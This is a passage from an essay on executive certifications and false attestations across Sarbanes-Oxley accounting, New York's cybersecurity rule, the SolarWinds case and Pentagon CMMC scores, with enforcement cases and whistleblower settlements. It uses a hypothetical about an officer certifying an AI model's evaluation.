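But companies can also raise profits by changing how they operate. They can cut advertising or research, offer discounts to bring sales forward, or produce more goods than they need, which lowers the reported cost of each unit sold by spreading fixed costs over more units. In a survey that Cohen and colleagues cite, 80% of managers said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target, and 55% said they would delay a project even if it meant a small loss in value. Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of these practices, such as unusually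 low cash flow, low discretionary spending and high production costs, and found that they increased after the Act. Companies that had just met a profit target, and so had the most obvious motive, relied less on accruals and more on operating decisions than similar companies had before the Act.

An officer can truthfully certify the accounts of a company that has cut its research budget to raise profit. The report is accurate because the company did spend less and earn more, but shareholders may be worse off than if it had fudged an estimate. Similarly, Dana Reyes's staff could run an easier evaluation instead of misreporting a hard one.

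The shift is less certain than it once looked. Cohen and colleagues' combined measure of real decisions was already above its trend in 2000 and 2001, so the rise began before the Act. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, retested the findings with different samples, definitions and later years. Their results supported many of the conclusions, but the two trends depended on some choices of method, and the trade-off between accruals and real decisions was weaker after the Act. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* reports nearly the opposite pattern. Both kinds of management fell at first, then accrual management returned to its old level while real management stayed below its old level. If that is right, the improvement in the accounts was temporary.

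Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, also found that after the Act companies had lower discretionary accruals and began to report losses sooner than gains. An officer who fears prison for overstating profits has an obvious reason to do this, since few people sue over profits that were too low. But cautious reports can still be inaccurate. A company that recognises too many losses this year can reverse them next year and report a recovery that never happened. Zhou (2008), in *Financial reporting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, called the early findings inconclusive because more conservative reports could be consistent with greater manipulation.

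### Separating the signature from the rest of the law

Even if every study agreed that accounts had improved, it would be hard to credit certification. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and barred audit firms from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited. It also required independent audit committees, protected whistleblowers and introduced the tests of controls. Arthur Andersen collapsed at the same time, and executives saw their peers at other companies arrested. Cohen and colleagues say their analysis cannot show whether the decline in accruals came from the Act or from events such as the publicity and the enforcement cases.

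Researchers would normally compare companies that had to certify with similar companies that did not. The SEC's order allowed this comparison because it covered only companies with more than $1.2 billion in revenue, but the Act's rules extended certification to the rest 15 days after the August deadline. Those 15 days were long enough to study share prices, as Hirtle did, but far too short to study the accuracy of annual accounts.

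From August 2002 until November 2004, officers certified reports without the annual audit of controls required by section 404. An improvement in 2003 therefore could not have come from completed audits, but it could have come from preparations for them or from any of the other reforms.

Some companies included certificates before the law required them, and *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) reports that these companies were less likely to inflate their profits. The author suggests that section 302 might add credibility to the companies that had not volunteered. But I'd expect the honest companies to volunteer, and if so, requiring every company to sign would remove the signal without making any of them more honest.

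### Warnings that never came

The claims about controls are easier to test, because a later correction sometimes proves them wrong. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts and demonstrably had weak controls when they made the original errors. Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness at the time. The others, and their auditors, had declared the controls effective, and the proportion reporting a weakness fell over time.

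Incentives seem to explain part of this. Companies were less likely to admit a weakness if they were large, needed to raise money, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to admit one if they were in poor financial health, had reported problems before, or had recently changed managers or auditors. A new finance chief can blame a weakness on their predecessor, but one who has certified the same controls for five years has to admit that the earlier certificates may have been wrong.

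The 32.4% figure probably makes the system look worse than it is. If certification leads a company to find and fix a weakness before any error reaches the accounts, the company never restates and so never enters the sample. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies whose weak controls did not lead to a restatement. Still, a warning would have been most useful to investors in the cases that did end in a restatement, and in about two-thirds of those they got none, even though the rules required an audit of the controls.

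A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News, 134 of them, about one in five, had reported material weaknesses before they announced the restatement. The American Accounting Association says the researchers found no evidence that anyone enforced section 404 against companies that had failed to report weaknesses, even when the failure looked intentional. Penalties were more likely for companies that had reported weaknesses.

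Officers have an incentive to declare weak controls effective. A company that admits to weak controls and later restates its accounts has left written proof that its managers knew about the problem, while one that declared its controls effective can say it was unaware. The researchers argued that regulators could already act against false reports on controls, since these arguably violate the federal law against misleading statements about material facts.

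### Scrushy, Jensen and the difficulty of proof

The HealthSouth case was the first major test of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's criminal penalty for false certification. The company had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion over several years. Weston Smith, a former finance chief, pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges that included false certification. All five finance chiefs who had served under Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, eventually pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Prosecutors also charged Scrushy, and former finance chiefs testified that he had directed the fraud. His lawyers argued that these subordinates had committed it and hidden it from him.

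In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted Scrushy on all 36 remaining counts. Nobody disputed that he had vouched for the accounts by signing, but prosecutors still had to prove what he knew, and their main witnesses had admitted fraud and were hoping for shorter sentences. In 2009 a judge in a shareholders' civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower, found him responsible and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

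Convictions under section 906 have remained rare, partly because prosecutors seldom need it. An executive who knowingly signs false accounts has usually also committed securities fraud or wire fraud, which carry sentences at least as long. If the jury doubts that the executive knew the accounts were false, the certification charge fails along with the fraud charges.

The civil rule requires less of the government, and the most important decision about it came from a case involving Basin Water, a small water-treatment company. The SEC accused Peter Jensen, the former chief executive, and Thomas Tekulve, the former finance chief, of counting six improper sales as revenue. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2013), the agency alleged that this had inflated revenue by 13% in 2006 and by 74% in 2007. The SEC's *Court Finds Defendants Not Liable in Financial Fraud Case* (2014)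 records that a judge rejected every claim after a trial without a jury.

In 2016 a federal appeals court overturned that judgment. It held that an officer breaks the certification rule by signing a false certificate as well as by failing to sign one. Under the ruling, as quoted by JD Supra, officers may not sign "without a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate". Sub-certifications are therefore legally useful, because an officer who questioned subordinates and kept their answers can show what that basis was.

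The majority did not decide what state of mind the SEC must prove. It cited another appeals court's view that rules of this kind do not require intent to deceive. A concurring judge would have required the SEC to prove that the officer knew the certificate was false or was reckless about it. The difference matters most for honest but careless officers, who could be liable only under the first view.

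The same decision strengthened section 304 of the Act. If misconduct forces a company to restate a financial report, that section requires its chief executive and finance chief to repay the bonuses, share awards and profits from selling shares that they received in the year after the report. The court ruled that they can owe this money even if someone else committed the misconduct. The SEC therefore does not have to prove what the officer knew, which prosecutors failed to do in Scrushy's case.

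Jensen's case ended in 2017, when the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered him to pay a $130,000 penalty and to reimburse $1,551,077 to a trust for the company (*Securities and Exchange Commission v. Peter L Jensen et al*). He agreed to this without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the court's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Peter L. Jensen*. The reimbursement was almost 12 times the penalty and came roughly ten years after the reports in question.

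## Cybersecurity: New York's annual certification and the SolarWinds case

An accountant can check a certified profit figure against contracts and receipts, but a certificate about computer security is harder to check because a firm can have weak defences for years without anyone breaking in. New York has required such certificates from banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and other financial firms since 2018. In 2023 it added the option of signing an admission that the firm fell short instead.

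### The original certificate

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) regulates these firms. Its cybersecurity rule, Part 500, took effect in March 2017. Among other things, firms must assess their own risks, report serious incidents within 72 hours and use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

The first certificates were due in February 2018. In NYDFS's *Certification of Compliance*, the board or a senior officer stated that they had reviewed documents and opinions from staff and outside vendors "as necessary", and that the cybersecurity programme complied to the best of their knowledge. A senior officer meant someone responsible for the management, operations and security of the firm's information systems (Lewis Brisbois, *Cybersecurity*), so the chief executive did not have to be involved.

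According to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*, a firm that had discovered any shortfall could not certify for that year, no matter how minor it was or how quickly the firm fixed it. A single unencrypted laptop was enough to prevent certification. The firm had to record larger problems and its plans for fixing them, but it kept this record in its own files unless NYDFS asked for it.

A firm with a shortfall could therefore either break the rule openly by not filing or sign anyway and hope that nobody checked. This probably encouraged false certificates. It also made true certificates less useful, since firms with good and bad security filed the same statement.

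### Certify or acknowledge

Under NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), a firm must file one of two documents by 15 April each year:

- In a **certification of material compliance**, the firm states that it "materially complied" with the rule during the previous calendar year. It must have enough data and documents to determine this accurately and to demonstrate it.
- In an **acknowledgement of noncompliance**, the firm states that it did not. It lists every section with which it failed to comply materially, describes the nature and extent of each failure, and either gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that it has finished them.

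The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign whichever document it files. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years, including a list of the systems that needed material improvement and what it did about them.

Because officers certify only that the firm "materially" complied, a failure as small as the laptop need not stop them from signing. *Reading the Fine Print* (Levine) quotes NYDFS's response to public comments, which said that "nowhere does Part 500 require perfect compliance". NYDFS also accepted that a firm that had violated the rule might still be able to certify, according to JD Supra's *New York raises the bar again*. But the section on certification does not define how large a failure has to be to count as material, so an officer who once relied on "to the best of my knowledge" can now rely on a generous reading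 of "materially".

Some commenters wanted either officer to be able to sign alone. NYDFS refused because one is in charge of the cybersecurity programme and the other is in charge of the business. Requiring both signatures is a sensible way to handle the tradeoff between knowledge and power, but it doesn't help at the smallest firms, where one person may hold both jobs. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed* tells insurance agents that in this case the same person signs in both spaces.

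The second option, acknowledging a shortfall, can make the certificates more accurate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms have a material shortfall. If all 1,000 certify, 80% of the certificates are true, but they don't help NYDFS identify the 200. If 150 of the 200 acknowledge their shortfalls instead, 850 firms certify, and 800 of those certificates, about 94%, are true. NYDFS also receives 150 descriptions of specific weaknesses. A similar form would let Dana Reyes admit that Northfield had skipped a required test, rather than choose between a false certificate and none.

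Whether firms acknowledge a shortfall depends on the consequences of doing so. Suppose a firm sees a 5% chance that NYDFS will discover a false certificate and fine it $2 million, for an expected cost of $100,000. If acknowledging the shortfall carries a 20% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $200,000, so lying is cheaper. The rules on weak financial controls seem to have created the same incentive.

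Several commenters asked for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for firms that met certain conditions. NYDFS declined. In a passage reproduced by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), it argued that acknowledgements could reveal very serious flaws, and that protection might lead many firms to file one "out of an abundance of caution". If every firm did so, acknowledgements would be as uninformative as certificates are when every firm files one. The Chamber replied that it mainly wanted protection for firms that could show they had complied. But this would make a certificate more valuable, so firms would be more tempted to file a false one unless someone checked the evidence first.

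The amended rule offers a weaker incentive. When NYDFS sets a penalty, it must consider the firm's good faith, its cooperation and whether it provided false or misleading information. A firm that admitted a problem should therefore pay less than one that lied about it, but the rule does not specify how much less.

In February 2025 NYDFS reminded firms to choose between the two documents (Orrick, *NYDFS reminds covered entities to submit notifications by April 15*, 2025). NYDFS does not appear to publish how many firms choose each, so outsiders currently can't tell whether the new form has made a difference. If only a handful of firms acknowledge shortfalls, it has probably changed little.

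### Four firms that certified falsely

Residential Mortgage Services, a home lender, certified its compliance for 2019 during a routine NYDFS examination. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the examiners found that in March 2019 an employee who handled mortgage applicants' personal data had answered an email that seemed to come from a business partner. The firm used multi-factor authentication, so the intruder's login attempts sent alerts to the employee. She approved access four times, even though she knew she was not trying to log in, according to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments*.

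The firm learned of the intrusion the next day and blocked it but did not investigate further, and it later paid $1.5 million. An officer with a checklist could truthfully have ticked "multi-factor authentication", and would have discovered that the certificate was false only by asking what staff did after the alarm.

National Securities, a brokerage that also sold insurance, certified its compliance for 2018 without properly implementing multi-factor authentication. It reported two phishing attacks to NYDFS, as the rule requires, and disclosed two more during the investigation, according to Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties* (2021). It had told other regulators, but not NYDFS, about two incidents. The firm paid $3 million, which Alston & Bird called the largest published penalty under the rule at the time.

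A month later two related insurers, First Unum and Paul Revere, agreed to pay $1.8 million. They too had lacked the required authentication, and Orrick's *NYDFS, insurance company reach $1.8 million cyber breach settlement* (2021) reports that the 2018 certification was false. Intruders had used phishing to take over several First Unum email accounts. In *NYDFS to covered entities*, Linklaters told clients that the case was a reason to take annual certifications seriously.

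Healthplex, which administers dental insurance, made false statements for longer. It filed its certifications on time for each year from 2018 to 2021, and NYDFS later called all four improper, according to the National Law Review. The investigation followed a 2021 phishing attack that exposed the data of tens of thousands of New Yorkers (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2025, *You've Got Mail*). In August 2025 Healthplex agreed to pay $2 million and to hire an outside auditor to test its authentication. Such an audit in 2018 might have prevented three of the four false certifications.

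The companies paid in all four cases, and the published accounts mention no penalty for anyone who signed. The amended rule does not set a separate penalty for signing officers either, although NYDFS keeps its powers under other laws.

NYDFS learned of these problems from an examination or after a break-in, and apparently never from the certificate itself, which was a bare statement filed without supporting documents. A firm with the same weaknesses that was neither examined nor breached could have kept certifying, so we can infer little from four cases about how many certificates are false. Insiders might expose more false certificates if they had a reason to come forward, as they do under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue government suppliers and share the proceeds.

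### The orders of 2025 and 2026

NYDFS has continued to fine firms for poor security, but the published findings often do not mention the annual certification. PayPal paid $2 million in January 2025 for using unqualified staff in key cybersecurity roles and providing inadequate training, according to the announcement reproduced in *PayPal to pay NYS $2M for violating DFS’s Cybersecurity Regulation* (Dissent, 2025). A PayPal analyst had found an online post explaining how to reach customers' tax forms, which showed their full Social Security numbers (Hunton, *NYDFS fines PayPal $2 million for cybersecurity failures*). Later that year, eight car insurers paid a total of $19 million after intruders took driving-licence numbers through online quotation tools (Wiley Rein, *Cyber enforcement hits hard*).

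None of the violations that lawyers and trade publications list for the main 2026 orders is a false certification:

- **Delta Dental** paid $2.25 million in April. It confirmed in July 2023 that hackers had reached its files but did not tell NYDFS until 15 December, as Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement with Delta Dental* (2026) explains. It also lacked adequate policies for deleting old data.
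- **Order Express**, a small money transmitter, paid $250,000 in August after ransomware encrypted half its servers. Its risk assessment did not consider threats specific to the company. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) calculates that the fine was at least 3.3% of annual revenue.
- **Rocket Mortgage** paid $2 million in November. According to Data Governance Signal's *NYDFS settles with Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper for $6.75m*, intruders had compromised its email seven times, and examiners learned of six of those incidents only during an examination.
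- **Mr. Cooper**, another mortgage company, paid $4.75 million on the same day. An attacker posing as an employee had persuaded its help desk to reset a password, then took personal data on nearly all its current and former customers.

These firms had presumably certified compliance for some of the years in question, and under the old all-or-nothing standard those certificates would have been wrong. NYDFS may not need an extra charge over the certificates, much as prosecutors seldom need the criminal penalty for false financial certificates. But if a firm pays a penalty for weak security and nothing more for wrongly certifying compliance, its officers have less reason to be careful about what they sign.

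NYDFS barred Delta Dental from recovering its fine from an insurer or deducting it from its taxes, according to Pillsbury.

The orders can't show whether the 2023 form works, because the incidents at Healthplex, PayPal and all four firms fined in 2026 began before the amendment took effect. NYDFS usually took two to five years to reach a settlement, and the first certificates under the new form date from 2024, so cases that test it may only now be reaching investigators.

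### The SolarWinds case

While New York fined companies, the SEC tried to hold SolarWinds' security chief personally liable. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to manage computer networks. Russian hackers altered Orion and used it to enter the systems of many companies and government agencies. The attack, known as Sunburst, was discovered in 2020.

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The case centred on a security statement on SolarWinds' website, in which the company told customers it used strong passwords and restricted access to its systems. The SEC alleged that staff knew this was untrue. In its amended complaint, which NYU SEED quotes, the agency described "long-standing, pervasive, systemic, and material cybersecurity deficiencies".

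No rule required Brown to sign the security statement, so it was not a certification. The SEC relied mainly on the general law against securities fraud, which also covers misleading statements on a website if they matter to investors. It also argued, more ambitiously, that weak cybersecurity amounted to a failure of internal accounting controls. *SEC Enforcement* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, described both this theory and the decision to charge a security chief as unusual.

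In July 2024 a federal judge rejected the accounting theory and dismissed most of the other claims, but he allowed a narrow fraud claim about the security statement to continue, including against Brown, as Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) explains. He did not decide whether the statement was false, because at that stage he had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true. For anyone drafting a certificate, the legal risk lies mainly in specific claims, such as how the company manages passwords, because a court can compare them with the facts. Saying that the company takes security seriously carries little risk, because nobody can show that this is false.

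The SEC's case against SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, never went to trial. The parties told the judge in July 2025 that they had agreed a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC voluntarily dismisses enforcement action against SolarWinds and its CISO* (2025), but on 20 November the SEC dropped the case permanently. The agency said only that it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees, as Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* notes. The company called the outcome a "vindication", according to Sivesind's *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC* (2025), but that is a stronger claim than an unexplained dismissal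 can support.

### Does personal liability make security chiefs more candid?

On the hopeful reading, a security chief who could be sued over a public statement will insist that it is true. If marketing wants to advertise strong password controls and the security chief knows that half the staff ignore them, the threat of a lawsuit is a good reason to refuse. A signature would give Reyes the same leverage over her head of sales.

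American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that many people in the industry feared the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and so discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. A fraud case of this kind depends on showing that a company's internal assessments contradicted its public statements. Later security chiefs could avoid the contradiction by correcting the public statements or by not writing the internal assessments. Leaving the assessments unwritten is dangerous because engineers need a written list of weaknesses to fix them.

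Security chiefs might also quit or refuse the job if they are liable but don't control the budget. The SEC charged Brown but not SolarWinds' chief executive, which gives some support to the worry that security chiefs will be made scapegoats. New York partly addresses these problems by requiring the chief executive to sign too. NYDFS told commenters that even a highly experienced security chief would be "ineffective" without enough staff and tools, and the chief executive is usually the person who can provide them.

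There is little evidence for either reading. Sivesind describes widespread relief in corporate security offices when the SEC dropped the case, so security chiefs evidently took the threat seriously. Their relief does not show whether the threat had made any of them write less or resign.

The legal rule also affects the incentive to write frank internal memos. In a fraud case like Brown's, such a memo mostly helps the plaintiff. Under New York's rule, an officer needs these memos to support a certification, and can use the acknowledgement to lawfully disclose the problems they describe. A firm could still fill its files with bland reports, so NYDFS would have to read some of them, preferably before a breach.

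## Security attestations by suppliers to the US government

The hackers behind Sunburst got into US government agencies through software the agencies had bought. The Pentagon alone relies on 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the GAO. With so many suppliers, the government can't inspect them all, so it relies partly on what they tell it. It has asked two groups for signed statements. Software companies signed a form, called an attestation, about how they write code, until the government dropped the common requirement in January 2026. Defence contractors report a security score, and a senior official confirms every year that the company complies.

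### The software form

President Biden issued an executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021, a few months after the discovery of Sunburst. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, followed it with memo M-22-18, which required agencies to obtain an attestation of secure development practices from the companies whose software they used. According to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*, the aim was to strengthen the software supply chain after several high-profile attacks.

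A second memo, M-23-16, clarified that the duty fell on the producer of the finished product. If a producer could not attest, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). In March 2024, OMB and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, released a single form for all agencies.

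The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company signed the form. The signer attested that the company followed certain practices when building its software, such as protecting the systems its programmers worked on and checking for known vulnerabilities. An officer or employee could therefore truthfully sign for a product with a serious flaw. The company did not normally have to attach evidence.

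Biden tried to change this in January 2025, days before leaving office. He said some suppliers promised good practices and then left well-known flaws unfixed. He ordered officials to write the form into federal procurement rules and to make suppliers submit evidence with it for CISA to check. President Trump withdrew these instructions in June 2025, saying they were burdensome and put compliance ahead of real security. Many in the industry took the withdrawal as a sign that the new administration disliked the form itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

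On 23 January 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded both Biden-era memos on software security. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes his complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Vought also argued that the policy had kept agencies from tailoring their own requirements and had neglected insecure hardware. Agencies no longer have to ask for the attestation form but may still do so after a risk assessment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

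The form was probably not very burdensome for large suppliers. Lipner, writing for the industry group SAFECode in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, says the group did not find the attestation especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would produce the necessary documents anyway. The group objected mainly that the form covered only some of the recommended practices. Small companies may have found the attestation harder.

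The criticism that the process was "unproven" is fairer. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the forms and what suppliers did, so we don't know how many forms were true. CISA's checks would have produced such a comparison, but the administration cancelled them seven months before it called the process unproven.

### A score between −203 and 110

Since 2017 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet the 110 security requirements in a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For the first few years hardly anyone checked whether they complied. In 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined 26 contractors at the request of the Secretary of Defense. According to Inside Defense, it found that contractors did not consistently use measures such as multi-factor authentication,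 and that the armed services had no process for verifying whether they did. The sample was not statistical, so the audit can't show how common the failures were.

Contractors now report a score, which makes their statements much more specific. A company starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it has not met:

**score = 110 − 5 × (serious gaps) − 3 × (moderate gaps) − 1 × (minor gaps)**

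A gap is serious if it could let an intruder significantly exploit the network or steal sensitive information, moderate if its effect is specific and confined, and minor if its effect is limited or indirect. Under the scoring rules in the eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a company can lose 5 points on each of 44 requirements, 3 on each of 14 and 1 on each of 51. The remaining requirement is a written security plan, without which no company can complete the assessment. A company that has met none of these 109 requirements loses 220 + 42 + 51 = 313 points and scores 110 − 313 = −203.

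Because the requirements carry different weights, a company that has met 100 of them could score 100 if its ten gaps are all minor, but 60 if they are all serious.

### The affirming official and the outside assessors

CMMC, the Pentagon's programme for checking compliance, has three levels. At Level 1, for the least sensitive information, the company assesses itself against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers all 110 requirements, and either the company or an authorised outside firm does the assessment, depending on the contract. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, which government assessors check.

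At every level, an "affirming official" must also sign. This is a senior representative responsible for the company's compliance and authorized to affirm it. Unlike New York's rule, the definition does not name a job, so the company has some choice about who signs. After each assessment, and every year after that, the official affirms that the company "has implemented and will maintain implementation of" all the applicable requirements. The statement has no qualifier such as "based on my knowledge", and it includes a promise about the future, which the finance chiefs of listed companies do not have to make.

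A company that reports some shortfalls can still obtain a conditional Level 2 status if it scores at least 88, which is 80% of the maximum, and nearly all its remaining gaps are worth one point each. It then has 180 days to close them. But a company that scores 60 cannot win a contract that requires Level 2 if it reports its score honestly, so it has a strong reason to report a higher one.

The Pentagon planned to phase in the outside checks. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment, and the second would have required many Level 2 contractors to pass an outside assessment from 10 November 2026. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase and began a 60-day review of the whole programme (Byte Back, 2026). The main reasons were the cost to small businesses and government research suggesting that many suppliers would leave the defence industry, according to SC Media's *Pentagon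 suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). In September the Pentagon ordered contracting officers to remove outside assessments from solicitations and contracts, according to Bright Defense's *CMMC Phase 2 Certification Rollout Suspended* (2026).

A Florida assessment firm has sued over the suspension, arguing that the Pentagon bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). Contractors must still report scores and submit annual affirmations, although the Pentagon has suspended most of the independent checking of those affirmations. SecureWorld's *The CMMC Phase II Suspension* says that government spot audits continue.

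The outside assessments might not have been very reliable at first. In its *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025), the Inspector General warned that the Pentagon could not be sure all the assessment firms were qualified, because it had not effectively followed its own procedures for vetting them.

### How accurate are the scores?

Pentagon assessors could check companies' self-reported scores by scoring the same companies and comparing the results, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published such a comparison. According to the consultancy ITG, the Pentagon's assessment method gives self-reported scores a "low" confidence rating simply because contractors produce the scores themselves.

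The best recent figures come from a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and benefits if contractors feel unprepared. The average score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier (MeriTalk, 2026). With an average that low, many contractors are evidently willing to report large gaps. The average is also 37 points below the score needed for conditional status, so many of these companies could not truthfully affirm compliance at Level 2.

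Contractors have also become less confident in their own scores. Of those that had submitted one, 65% were extremely or very confident that it was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. Perhaps the approach of outside assessments led them to examine their scores more closely, in which case their earlier confidence was misplaced. The survey can't confirm this because it did not check the scores.

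### MORSECORP

A contractor that reports a false score can face a claim under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against fraudulent contractors. The Justice Department has used the law in cases of poor cybersecurity since 2022, according to Starks (2026) in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment generally owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company gains little by keeping its managers from learning that a score is false.

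According to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm, a whistleblower's complaint under the Act stays sealed while the government investigates, and if the case succeeds, the whistleblower receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

MORSECORP, an aerospace engineering company in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP left the old score in the Pentagon's database until June 2023, 11 months after the consultant's finding and three months after the government served a subpoena. The company accepted responsibility for these facts and agreed to pay $4.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

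A company that scores 104 has failed to meet at most six requirements. One that scores −142 has lost 252 points, which means it has failed to meet at least 56 requirements, more than half of the total. Strict marking could explain some of this difference, because under the current rules a company must satisfy every objective within a requirement, and draft policies do not count as evidence. But MORSECORP admitted that it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the month it reported 104.

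The consultant's assessment did not correct the record, because the consultant reported only to MORSECORP. According to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, Kevin Berich, the company's head of security, then filed a complaint against the company and its chief executive. Berich's lawyers say he raised the failures in January 2023, according to SecurityWeek. Berich's reward was $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement. The Justice Department's announcement mentions no payment by the chief executive.

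Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls this the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after a worse outside assessment. An annual affirmation requirement might have shortened the delay. If MORSECORP had needed to affirm its score each January, someone would have had to sign in January 2023, when the company already had the consultant's score of −142, and could hardly have claimed that leaving the old score in place was an oversight.

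### What exposed the false statements

The government also alleged that Georgia Tech and its contracting affiliate reported a campus-wide score of 98 in December 2020, although no campus-wide computer system existed. According to the government's complaint, former employees said the score described a "fictitious" environment (Justice Department, 2024). The contracts paid for cyber-defence research at a laboratory that allegedly ran no antivirus software until December 2021. The affiliate settled without any finding of liability (Justice Department, *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*).

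In four other settlements, the government alleged that companies had claimed payment while failing to meet the security requirements in their contracts. The published accounts of these settlements do not mention a false score. Two are from 2026, ILC Dover's in November and the one described in the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, reported its own violations and received credit for cooperating, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

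| Company | Paid | Who exposed the problem | Reward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million | Former director of cybersecurity | $2.35 million | Starks |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Former director of engineering | $1.51 million | Alston & Bird |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Head of security | $851,000 | Justice Department |
| Honeywell Aerospace | $2.04 million | Former employee | $375,823 | Justice Department |
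| Aero Turbine and its owner | $1.75 million | The company itself | None | Justice Department |
| Georgia Tech's affiliate | $875,000 | Two former members of the cybersecurity team | $201,250 | Justice Department |

Insiders exposed five of the six cases. Most of these insiders had worked in security or engineering, where they could check their company's claims against its computer systems. New York's regulator instead learned of false certificates through examinations and break-ins.

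The pattern partly reflects the law, which pays insiders to come forward. These cases can't be used to estimate how many false scores have gone unreported. They also provide little evidence about the affirming official, because the conduct predates November 2025, when contracts began to include the annual affirmation.

Still, a reward for insiders could make detection much more likely, especially when many people know the truth. Suppose 30 engineers at Northfield know that a statement is false and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 60%, six times the 10% in the earlier deterrence example. If only three people know, the chance falls to about 9%. An outside assessor is more useful in that case, if the findings also reach the government. CMMC's assessors must send their findings to the Pentagon as well as the contractor,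 so an official assessment of MORSECORP in July 2022 would have given the government the score of −142 almost a year earlier.

Under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers receive a share of the money the government recovers. If Dana Reyes signed a false transparency report about a model that Northfield sold only to private customers, the government would usually have no money to recover, and an engineer who reported her would need another law for protection or payment.

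## Chief information officers who had to sign: US federal IT projects and TSB Bank

Chief information officers (CIOs), who run an organisation's computer systems, often have to vouch for work that other people are still doing, whereas a defence contractor's officer affirms the state of the company's own systems. Congress gave federal agency CIOs this kind of duty in December 2014. TSB, a British bank, asked its CIO to do the same in April 2018, days before a change of computer systems that went badly wrong.

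### Federal software projects

The US government has spent a lot of money on software projects that failed. The Defense Department cancelled a combat-support system in 2012 after spending more than $1 billion on it. The Farm Service Agency spent about ten years and at least $423 million on software for processing farmers' benefits, but the software had only about a fifth of its planned functions when the agency stopped work on it in 2014.

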